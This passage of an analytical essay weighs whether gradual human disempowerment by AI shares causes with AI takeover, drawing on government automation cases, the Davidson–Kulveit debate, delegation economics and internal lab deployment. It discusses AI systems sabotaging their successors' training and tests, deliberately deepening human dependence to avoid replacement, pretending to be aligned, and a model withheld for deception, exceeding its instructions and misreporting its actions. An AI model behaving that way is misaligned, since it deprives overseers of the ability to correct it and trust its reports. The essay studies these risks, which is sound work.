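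This dispute leaves the comparison with AI only partly supported. Oil money may help a dictatorship survive, but there is much less reason to think it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. On this evidence, AI revenue would be more dangerous for people who do not yet have political rights than for those who do.

Oil does not replace soldiers, police or clerks, so even the richest oil state needs people to run it. AI might remove a government's need for both taxpayers and officials, in which case the comparison with oil states would understate the danger. On the other hand, oil money often goes straight to a state-owned company, while AI profits now go mainly to private firms. A government would have to tax those profits, and could face organised resistance that an oil ministry does not. No country has yet lost its need for both groups,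 so there is no direct historical test.

### AI in government in 2025 and 2026

Governments are using much more AI, but they are still far from that point. In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office reported that 11 federal agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Like the adoption figures for firms, these counts do not measure how much agencies delegate to AI.

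Some governments link AI to having fewer staff. In March 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that officials should not spend their time on tasks that AI could do faster and just as well. Later that month the government announced a 15% cut in its administrative costs by 2030, which the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, expected to remove about 10,000 jobs. As with the layoffs at Block, it is hard to know how many of these jobs ministers would have cut without AI. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an AI agent for its public website, starting with help for jobseekers. Guiding people through forms gives an agent less authority than deciding whether they get paid would.

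The US government came closer to handing decisions over to AI. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that an engineer working on the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme had used AI to identify contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The software read only the beginning of each contract. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer said that nobody should follow its recommendations without checking them, and the department said that staff did review them. How well this review protected against mistakes depends on how long staff spent on each contract and whether they knew what it was for.

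In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had previously helped people obtain documents on the government's website. The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, and the appointment alone does not mean that it awards contracts without human approval. In December 2025 the head of the state agency that developed Diella was under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The people who choose an AI system's instructions and data can still take bribes.

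In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that an automated system had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024. Parliament had changed the law to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the system kept cancelling payments without this step. The error affected far fewer people than Robodebt did, but it shows that a government can remove human judgement from a decision even when the law requires it, and even just after a scandal about doing so.

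### When automation could help citizens

Human officials can be arbitrary too. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and 88% with another in the same building. Software that always treated the same case the same way would remove this variation between judges. It would also be available at night and in many languages, and could find people entitled to benefits they have never claimed. Kulveit and colleagues accept that an automated state might have less petty corruption and better services, even as its citizens lost influence over it.

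Applying a rule consistently helps only if the rule is fair. A compliance officer who misunderstood income averaging could have harmed the people in a few hundred files, whereas Robodebt made the same mistake nationwide. Outsiders can also find a consistent mistake more easily, provided they can see the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, give people a clear way to seek review and let an independent body audit the systems. The Australian Government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

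An agency could also automate only the decisions that favour the claimant. In the benefits office with 1,200 claims a week, software could approve the 240 simplest valid claims and pass every possible refusal or debt to a person. The queue would shrink just as fast, and most of the software's mistakes would cost the treasury money instead of leaving someone without food. Generous mistakes can also become expensive, as the Dutch compensation payments showed. That risk makes this design less attractive to a finance ministry than one like Robodebt, which was supposed to pay for itself by finding debts.

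## Does gradual disempowerment require misaligned AI?

Robodebt's software did what the department had built it to do, and it still harmed hundreds of thousands of people. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could also lose its influence over the economy and the state to AI that works as intended. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that the convincing versions of this scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. He posted the piece as rough notes after a couple of days' work, and Kulveit and some of his co-authors responded in the comments.

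They disagree about less than this suggests. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence once the state no longer needs their work, even if nobody sets out to seize power. He doubts that the executives, officials and large investors at the top would lose theirs too. He guesses that if alignment is solved, the chance of everyone losing influence is about a tenth of the chance he gives to extreme power concentration or to a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. One co-author objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst ones, and Davidson qualified his summary.

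### Whether people would keep their capital

When AI does all the work, people earn no wages, but some still own companies, land and computer chips. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to these owners. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because copies are easy to make. Owners could also have AI invest for them, so they would not fall behind for lack of skill. One reply was that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage.

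Kulveit cites *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay about how England's landowners and other aristocrats lost their economic dominance. During the Industrial Revolution, factories and railways began to earn better returns than land. Landowners could have kept their share of the economy by investing in all the new businesses, but many were too new or too small to buy into. Industrialists often started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they needed little of the landowners' money. The essay adds that investors know less about a company than its managers do, and that this gap would widen if AI ran the company.

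Small losses could add up. If 1% of the wealth people own passed to AI systems in each round of investment, and the systems kept it, the human share of the economy would halve after 69 rounds. At 10%, it would halve after about seven. People could still become much richer, since half of an economy that has grown tenfold is five times what they started with. This is roughly the outcome predicted in the essay, and it is the relative form of disempowerment.

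But England's landowners lost their position to other people, so humanity as a whole still owned everything. For humanity's share to shrink, AI systems must be able to keep what they earn. Davidson sees no competitive reason to let them, because an owner can let an AI make money without oversight and still own the proceeds. The essay partly agrees that there is little direct economic incentive to build fully independent agents, but it predicts that they will come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow loosening of control. Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, where he expects many people to set their agents free because a free agent would pursue their goals more efficiently.

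Owning capital also only helps people who can buy the right kind. A co-author noted in the comments that most Americans and Canadians then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Another commenter replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. If so, the gains go to the few people with access, which supports Davidson's prediction of power concentration.

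### Taxes, property and the British Crown

A government could also tax AI income and give the money to people. Davidson thinks it could easily take more than half of that income. So that people don't depend on new payments every year, the government could give everyone a lump sum, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. A grant of $500,000 that earned 5% a year would pay $25,000 a year.

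Kulveit replies that taxes and property rights last only as long as the state enforces them, and the state may stop serving its citizens. Davidson asks why this would matter more than it does today, when property already depends on the state. A co-author answers that workers can recover from a theft. If the government took away the $25,000 grant, someone who also earns $40,000 in wages would still have the wages, while someone with no job would have nothing.

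Mowshowitz supports such a tax but doubts it would be easy to collect. Nearly all income might come from AI, directly or indirectly, and people acting on an AI's instructions could disguise where the money came from. A tax on all large incomes would avoid the need to separate AI income from other income, though a government would still have to be willing to impose it.

People may have little say in how the state spends the money it collects in their name. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors collected customs from about the 13th century. At first the monarch had a large say in what they charged and could spend the revenue. The authority still bears the monarch's title, but the monarch now has practically no say in what it charges or how the revenue is spent. Citizens could likewise remain the formal owners of companies and the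 formal source of political authority while AI systems made the decisions.

A commenter objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly and gradually. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up most of their remaining powers knowing what had happened to these earlier kings. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in the rest, which is closer to the usual account of AI takeover.

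Other comments described less violent causes. Medieval kings justified their position by settling disputes between powerful lords, and they lost that justification as they gathered real power for themselves. Some aristocrats who read commoners such as Voltaire became convinced that the people should have more power. The Crown is good evidence that formal authority can become empty, but not that this happens without a struggle. The people who took the king's powers wanted them. An AI that does not seek power would have no such motive, so competition or institutional habit would have to cause the transfer of power instead.

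### What owners come to want

If people own nearly everything, they also decide which films, news and ideas find buyers. Davidson expects this to protect them, because people harmed by AI content would visibly do badly and lose influence, while others would copy those who did well.

Kulveit thinks this gets the order wrong, because culture shapes what consumers want. He points to anonymous accounts on X, run by people in India and Pakistan who live mainly on what their posts earn. He thinks these accounts influence Elon Musk's views, even though Musk is more than ten million times as rich. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, and that ideas that really damaged Musk would also have reduced his power. A co-author argued that ownership offers little protection, because people already produce clickbait for money and shareholders would expect their companies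 to produce more of it.

Whether groups favouring human control can win people over may depend on how much money it takes to hold their attention. One commenter imagined that these groups paid for 1% of AI-made content and their opponents for 99%. If even a small budget buys content that is close to maximally engaging, people could still choose the side they found more appealing. But if engagement keeps rising with spending, the side with the larger budget would probably win.

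### Whether leaders would see the danger and stop

Davidson finds it hardest to believe that the most powerful people would let themselves be disempowered. He says that a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that dozens of people control them. If alignment were solved, these people could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. Christiano had earlier told Critch something similar about company boards.

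They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose two leaders each gain 3 a year if both hold back. A leader who breaks the agreement gains 5 that year, after which both race and gain 1 a year. Holding back is better for any leader who values each year at least half as much as the one before. A leader who expects to lose office soon might still race, and so might one who could win the race for good within the year.

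Those who replied question almost every part of this. Kulveit does not think dozens of people control states or large corporations, because the person at the top often serves the organisation more than directs it. A co-author expects some leaders to accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leave everything to their AI. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others to accept too, because they need power now to have any later. Even leaders who want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

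Davidson raised another obstacle when he tried to make the best case against his own view. Before one country's AI could vouch for another country's AI, it would have to inspect that AI's training data and code. The second country might refuse for fear that the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets.

Truthful advice may also be scarce. Companies could sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and eventually believe their own marketing. Davidson thinks this is unlikely to go far, because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and companies could keep truthful models for their own use. Leaders who receive good advice may ignore it, as the Australian government did when its lawyers warned it in 2014 about the income averaging behind Robodebt. But those officials were risking other people's money, and a leader whose own power was at stake would have a much stronger reason to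 listen.

Ordinary citizens may not get AI advisers as good as their leaders'. Duvenaud told Wiblin that a government is unlikely to let people have AI that could organise a coup or an effective protest, and would keep the most capable models for itself. Leaders would then be well informed, while everyone else would depend on them.

Davidson also thinks much of the work on this problem can wait, because gradual change gives people time to study it and AI to help them respond. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period too, in which goods and services become very cheap. In his account, the frightening phase comes later, when people have to compete with machines for land or energy and may have lost the means to object. Mowshowitz accepts that people could fall back on asking an aligned AI to solve the problem, but warns that they might already have taken irreversible steps.

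### Four meanings of "aligned"

Kulveit and Davidson also mean different things by "solving alignment". Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything outrageous. He thinks people could lose control to such AI. He agrees that gradual disempowerment would require misalignment if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity would want on careful reflection. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by always naming whom an AI is aligned to, and notes that alignment with the developer may reduce users' control.

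Suppose the shop's owner retires and gives an investment agent $1 million. She tells it to earn the highest lawful return over 20 years and not to bother her with questions, and it obeys perfectly.

The developer is satisfied because the agent follows the law and the customer keeps paying. By Kulveit's standard, the agent is aligned. If the developer began to earn commissions from certain funds, it might prefer an agent that favoured those funds. That agent would be aligned with the developer but would serve the owner worse.

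The agent is also aligned with its user, and she benefits from this. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same rate of return. If she holds a millionth of the world's wealth today, she would still hold a millionth after the economy had grown a hundredfold. People with no savings would still have nothing. This is how Davidson pictures capital protecting its owners and concentrating power.

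Faithful agents can still leave their users collectively worse off. Suppose a million owners each control a small company through such an agent. Replacing a company's last human managers earns its owner $1,000 but weakens people's bargaining power, at a cost of $5,000 spread evenly over the million owners. An agent told to maximise its owner's return replaces the managers, since she bears only half a cent of the cost. When all the agents do this, each owner gains $1,000 and loses $5,000. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that individually aligned AI systems can form harmful collectives. Davidson would expect the agents to notice the loss and propose an agreement to keep the managers. Mowshowitz would expect owners who stayed out of any agreement to do better than those who joined.

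The owner could also be a pension fund, whose agent obeys the fund's written mandate to earn the highest return. If one trustee asks the agent to keep human managers in the companies it controls, it declines because this would lower the return. Kulveit expects most AI in institutions to work like this, serving the institution's interests over the wishes of the people who head it. He thinks both the state and its citizens would resist a government AI that served the president personally, since this would move the country from a republic towards a dictatorship. Davidson asks why the people in charge would not see the problem and change the AI's goals. He also asks why an AI that served the state would neglect the state's formal duty to protect its people.

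The trustees could vote to change the mandate if the law allowed it and members did not leave for funds with higher returns. If they could not change it, they would have lost control of the agent even though it had never disobeyed them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists goal misalignment and the inability to set or reset goals as separate ways of losing control.

An agent aligned with humanity would refuse to replace the managers, because others would lose more than its owner gained. Refusing would mean disobeying its owner, so no agent can always both obey its owner and serve humanity. Few investors would pay for an agent that turned down lawful profits. Even this agent might not leave people in charge. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an AI with a correct goal of promoting human welfare could still have reason to weaken people's power to overrule it.

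Davidson thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, and that refusing might be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a better decision-maker could give them more of what they want. This argument is persuasive if the AI serves humanity, but less so if it carries out a pension fund's mandate to the letter. It is also easier to accept if people can later take back control of the decisions.

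The dispute is about substance as well as wording. Davidson wrote that if AI met only Kulveit's weaker standard, he would still worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

### AI that is somewhat misaligned

The two sides come closest to agreeing about AI that does well on whatever people can check, serves them less well elsewhere and does not seek power. Davidson considers this a distinct and coherent threat but is not convinced it is likely. He tests it with a scenario in which about 20 companies and several rival blocs of countries build leading AI systems, and hundreds of firms adapt them for customers. Whoever deploys these systems most freely gets ahead. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, such as that an AI's own projects deserve resources too, and they prefer AI that plays down the long-term consequences. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must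 use AI that diverts more than 99% of what it produces to things nobody values.

Davidson's story involves milder misalignment than most arguments about takeover. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that some researchers define misalignment broadly enough to cover any unintended behaviour caused by a flaw in an AI's objectives. To argue that misalignment leads to human disempowerment, they need a much stronger form of it, such as AI that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. Davidson's story requires less because competition spreads the flawed systems.

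Davidson's main objection is that a middling level of alignment may not last. Companies would set millions of AI systems to work on improving alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, and they would have years to do it. If these systems were aligned enough to make progress, they would build better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. If they were not, they might sabotage the work, in which case the threat would again be power-seeking AI. If they simply failed to help, Davidson thinks people would probably notice, because the systems would not be trying to hide it.

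This argument depends on whether more capable AI keeps bringing new flaws. Suppose that agents make 10 harmful choices in every 1,000. Each new generation fixes the flaws behind 60% of these choices, but its new abilities bring flaws that cause 3 more per 1,000. The rate falls to 7, then 5.8, and eventually settles at 5. If later generations fixed the flaws behind 90% of these choices, the rate would settle at about 3.3. It would approach zero only if new abilities stopped bringing new flaws. These numbers are invented, but Davidson acknowledges that alignment may get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complex.

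Firms might also not use a solution to alignment even if one existed. A co-author expects aligned AI to perform noticeably worse or cost more, and expects competition to stop firms from adopting it as a result. AI would then stay somewhat misaligned for commercial reasons, however good alignment research became. If these disadvantages were small or shrank quickly, Davidson's argument would be much stronger.

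Selection by people could also preserve hidden flaws. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that people copy more often if they classify them as aligned. Being aligned reduces a system's copies by a share *c*, and being caught as self-directed reduces them by a share π, so alignment spreads if π is larger than *c*. If *c* is 5% and π is 20%, aligned systems leave 95 copies for every 80 that openly self-directed ones leave. But the model also includes self-directed systems that pretend to be aligned. If pretending reduces their copies by only 2%, they leave 98, and after 50 generations from an equal start they outnumber the aligned systems by almost five to one. Better detection would increase that reduction, but as long as it stayed below *c*, people would go on selecting systems that only looked aligned.

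## Where the two risks rise together and where they part

Suppose every country required a person to approve each decision a firm's AI agents make, and firms complied, but AI companies could still develop and use AI in their own laboratories. If commercial delegation is a shared cause of takeover and gradual disempowerment, this rule should make both less likely.

One danger might instead cause the other. People who have lost their skills and influence may be easier to overpower. In that case, helping them keep their skills would make takeover less likely even if firms delegated as much as before. Or misaligned agents may take influence away from people, in which case better alignment would protect that influence without any change in delegation.

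The two risks might also grow at the same time by coincidence. Laboratories could be building AI systems that might seize power while firms replace their staff with other systems that never would. The rule would then slow disempowerment but leave an AI takeover about as likely as before.

Nobody has run this experiment, and more than one explanation could be partly right. The table lists the possible cases, using "aligned" to mean that agents do what their owners want.

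| | Aligned agents | Misaligned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Firms delegate little | Takeover is unlikely and people keep their influence | Takeover could start in a laboratory, but until then people keep their influence |
| Firms delegate a lot | Takeover is unlikely, but people may gradually lose their influence | Takeover could start in many places, and people may gradually lose their influence anyway |

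More delegation raises the danger of disempowerment whether or not the agents are aligned. It raises the danger of an AI takeover only if they are misaligned, and its effect then depends on how dangerous the laboratories already are. Suppose laboratories create a 9% chance of takeover and commercial delegation creates an independent 1% chance. A rule that removed the risk from commercial delegation would lower the total from about 10% to 9%. If the two figures were swapped, the same rule would lower the total from about 10% to 1%.

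### Takeover from inside a laboratory

A company can lose control of AI it has never sold. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced AI themselves before anyone else could. They thought companies might even release less of it to stay ahead of rivals.

Using AI this way is also delegation, because agents write research code, prepare training data and help test new models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how a company could lose control as a result. A misaligned agent could influence its successor's training to make it misaligned too, and could sabotage the tests that would reveal this. The successor would be more capable and could do the same to the next model.

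Much of the evidence comes from AI companies' own reports. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Monitoring software flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of those, or at most about one in a million of all transcripts. People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model.

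Laboratories have much the same reason to drop human review as the shop had when approvals took four hours. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, including 10 hours of human checks. Skipping the checks would save 10% of the time. If AI does the other 90 hours of work in nine, the project takes 19 hours, and skipping the checks would save more than half of that. Laboratories also expect that the first of them to have AI that helps build its own successors may keep the lead for a long time. Competition can therefore push a laboratory to delegate even if it has no customers.

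This makes the common-cause claim more convincing for delegation in general than for commercial delegation. A rule about how firms serve customers would not cover the laboratories. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), existing AI rules can miss them too, because the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear. A rule on commercial delegation might still help indirectly, since AI companies use the money from selling agents to develop better ones.

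Pistillo and colleagues write that this year's first serious real-world incidents of lost control all began with AI that companies were using internally. The break-in at Hugging Face was one of them. This suggests that such incidents are currently more likely to start in laboratories than in ordinary firms, although an ordinary firm might not notice one or might keep it quiet.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described internal debates about these models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.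 People at both companies had also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how many of their colleagues agree with them.

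Keeping the strongest models internal would resemble the imagined rule. Other firms could not delegate to these models, so those firms' staff might keep their jobs and influence for longer. But the models could still help build their successors, and the danger of takeover might not fall at all.

### Disempowerment by obedient agents

Davidson doubts that everyone would lose their influence to well-aligned AI, but most people might. Kulveit and colleagues think such a loss of influence could happen without any single transformative advance in AI.

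*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes another way people could be disempowered, which does not depend on them losing their jobs. An AI that tries to give people what they want can succeed by changing what they want. Suppose the shop's owner likes to choose between three suppliers for every large order, and the agent learns from how satisfied she is. Presenting the choices well takes work, and she will sometimes regret her pick. She is easier to satisfy if the agent gets her used to accepting a single recommendation. She then makes fewer decisions, even though the agent has not sought power. The paper therefore proposes measuring how AI affects people's agency separately from whether it does what they want.

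This agent could be called misaligned, because its owner never asked it to change her habits. The example would then belong in the right-hand column of the table, but it would still be a poor example of takeover risk, since the agent gains nothing it could use to resist her.

### Better alignment makes delegation more attractive

Alignment researchers aim to make takeover less likely, but their work also gives firms a reason to delegate more. Under the review condition, an agent needs less review if it makes fewer costly errors, whether because it has become more accurate or because it is better aligned.

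Suppose agents take a dangerous action in one of every 100,000 unreviewed tasks, and firms delegate a million such tasks, resulting in ten dangerous actions. Better alignment then cuts the rate to one in a million, and firms respond by delegating five million tasks. The number of dangerous actions falls to five, but people give up five times as many decisions as before. The risk of takeover has probably fallen, while the risk of disempowerment has grown. If firms had instead delegated more than ten times as many tasks, there would also be more dangerous actions than at the start.

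Economic theory supports the idea that firms would respond this way. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises the economist Wouter Dessein's result that delegation is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to those of the person delegating. It also cites Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. The shop's owner keeps her formal authority however much she delegates, but the agent that knows the suppliers gains real authority.

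However, firms may not wait for good alignment. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove that trusting an agent with every possible decision is rational only if its values are almost perfectly aligned with the owner's. Roughly, the agent must share any preference between options that the owner would have after learning the agent's beliefs and goals. But trusting an agent with one kind of task can be rational even if it is clearly misaligned, because it may know more or have more options than the owner.

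For example, a shop's human buyer might find chargers for $10 each. An agent that searches thousands of suppliers could find them for $8, but it gives too much weight to customer reviews and picks a popular brand at $8.50. The owner still saves $1.50 on each. She might sensibly hand over one task after another until the agent runs the shop, although she would never have trusted it with whatever decision came up. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that a more capable agent faces different decisions from a person, such as high-stakes negotiations with other machines. She could learn little from the agent's record on chargers about how it would handle those.

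People do not always delegate to AI that shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors' replies to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for their children. The first advisor recommended the decision that the person's values favoured and gave the person's own reasons. The second recommended the same decision for different reasons, and the third shared the person's reasons but recommended the opposite decision. For advice, people most often chose the third. When they considered giving the advisors new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the first. But they rejected all three in 38% of choices about letting an advisor act for them, compared with 12% when they would only consult it.

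Better alignment may therefore increase delegation less in private life than in business. The tasks in the experiment were hypothetical and participants lost nothing by refusing, whereas a firm that refuses must keep paying wages. Familiarity may also reduce people's reluctance. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), a study of an agent that handles email, as the agent's behaviour became more predictable, people grew more comfortable letting it act. People would trust a misaligned agent just as much if it behaved well in ordinary situations.

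*AI Safety* (2024) argues, more radically, that safety measures might delay an AI system's first serious failure until the system is more powerful. It compares them to a rock climber's chalk, which improves her grip but, if she is certain to fall eventually, only lets her fall from higher up. This could happen if firms gave a well-behaved agent more money and access every year until something went wrong. But the argument holds only if the failure is inevitable and the delay makes it worse. Good safety measures might prevent the failure, or give people time to learn how to survive it.

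### Less competition and more alarm

A monopoly could also push the risks in different directions. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss an American government commission's proposal for a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence before any other country does. A project without rivals could spend longer checking its agents' work, which would make an AI takeover less likely. But if it succeeded, a few people would control AI that nobody else could match, and everyone else might lose their influence to them.

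Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would let this happen. They expect China to respond with hostile countermeasures, and they warn that officials in a race between states might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. The project could then both concentrate power further and raise the risk of takeover.

An agreement to slow the race might work better than a monopoly. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that many alignment techniques make AI less likely to take over but more useful to people who want to dominate others. Less racing between companies or states, however, should reduce both dangers. The paper calls measures that do this "uniform improvements" and suggests that social measures qualify more often than technical ones. It compares takeover with misuse, so it does not show that these measures would also prevent gradual disempowerment.

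A serious accident could slow delegation too. Carlsmith notes that after the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing lost tens of billions of dollars in cancelled orders on top of its direct costs. If misaligned agents caused a comparable disaster without taking over, firms might bring back human staff, and governments might require them to. The misalignment would then have protected people's influence. Obedient agents would cause fewer such disasters, so disempowerment might meet less resistance if alignment went well.

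Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people may resist before any disaster occurs. He criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Fear of losing their jobs or their say could lead people to organise against AI and change its course. The criticism is fair, although his historical examples show only that resistance is possible. Resistance would have to come while people still had enough influence to succeed.

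### How dependence ties the risks together

Dependence on AI is the clearest case of one risk increasing the other. A shop that no longer employs buyers will hesitate to switch off a purchasing agent it suspects is misaligned, and the same could be true of a whole economy. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this dependence to reliance on the power grid, which nobody can shut down without immense harm.

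Misaligned agents could also deliberately increase dependence. If the shop's agent would be more likely to reach its goal if nobody could replace it, it could advise the owner to stop training new buyers, or organise the supplier records so that only another AI could use them. Both steps might look like ordinary savings. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that an agent that set a laboratory's research agenda could favour designs that people would find harder to monitor.

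If dependence on AI is an important link between the two risks, measures that preserve people's ability to do the work without it should reduce both, even while firms keep delegating. These measures would do less against an AI that seized control of a laboratory before the rest of the economy had come to rely on it.

### How others classify the two risks

Hendrycks and colleagues treat growing dependence on AI as a kind of loss of control, which they call "erosion of control." The other two kinds they list are the deliberate release of a dangerous agent and automated AI research that outruns its safeguards. In their account, many small decisions that each saved time or money could leave people on the margins of their own economy.

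This definition makes gradual disempowerment and takeover two forms of loss of control, but it doesn't show that they have the same cause. Heart attacks and car crashes both kill people, for example, but seat belts only reduce deaths from crashes. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that different routes to AI catastrophe need not share causes or safeguards, and that evidence for one step does not support a whole route.

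In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) divides the risks by how a catastrophe develops. She calls a risk decisive if an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A risk is accumulative if many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Her example of an accumulative risk is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and AI-made propaganda has destroyed much of people's trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, and the weakened world collapses under the economic crash, riots and wars that follow.

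*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment in one category, gradual loss of control. The two overlap, but Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends in collapse, while gradual disempowerment could leave people comfortable in an economy that works well without them. Her scenario could also involve both misalignment and disempowerment, because a misaligned agent could trigger the collapse of a society that had become too dependent on AI to cope.

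For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Such a network might notice if half the shops in a country could no longer buy stock without their AI agents. Stopping a laboratory from letting its agents train their own successors would require central control.

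## Liability, insurance and reliability requirements as brakes

Governments, courts and insurers can slow delegation without banning it. A firm keeps human review as long as it costs less than the errors it catches would, so anything that raises the cost of errors favours review. Liability makes the firm pay for more of the harm it causes, and insurance turns a possible future loss into a yearly bill. A reliability requirement forbids the firm to drop review until errors are rare, even if dropping it sooner would save money.

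### How errors add up over a long task

Unreliable agents discourage delegation even without a rule, because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, since 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37. The last column of the table shows what the shop saves by having a clerk review the finished task, assuming the clerk catches 60% of faulty tasks and each uncaught one costs $2,000.

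| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Loss prevented per review |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | $761 |
| 99.9% | 90% | $114 |
| 99.99% | 99% | $12 |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | $1.20 |

If reviewing such a long task costs $100, the shop keeps the clerk when the agent succeeds at 99.9% of steps and drops the reviews when it succeeds at 99.99%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and the agent never corrects itself. An agent that repaired nine out of ten of its own mistakes would do about as well as one that made a tenth as many, so the shop might drop the reviews sooner than the success rate per step suggests.

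A legal requirement that only sets a maximum error rate also loosens as models improve. Suppose a regulator lets agents approve loans alone once they make no more than one serious error in 10,000 decisions. The rule allows ten serious errors a year if lenders delegate 100,000 decisions, and 1,000 if they delegate ten million. A limit on the total number of errors would become stricter as delegation grew, but the regulator would have to divide it among the lenders.

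### The model that OpenAI held back

An agent can be good at finishing tasks and still be misaligned. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

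*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it reported its actions properly. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A requirement that counted only finished tasks might well have let this model through. An agent that misreports its actions also makes human review less effective, because reviewers often rely on its account.

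The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up sales over misalignment, but OpenAI's reasons are hard to know. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened two months earlier, Florida was already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI also set the standard itself and could lower it. The delay was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Cancelling a release does not stop a company from using a model internally, which is why OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats research, internal use and release as separate stages with their own safeguards.

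### Decisions that firms keep for people

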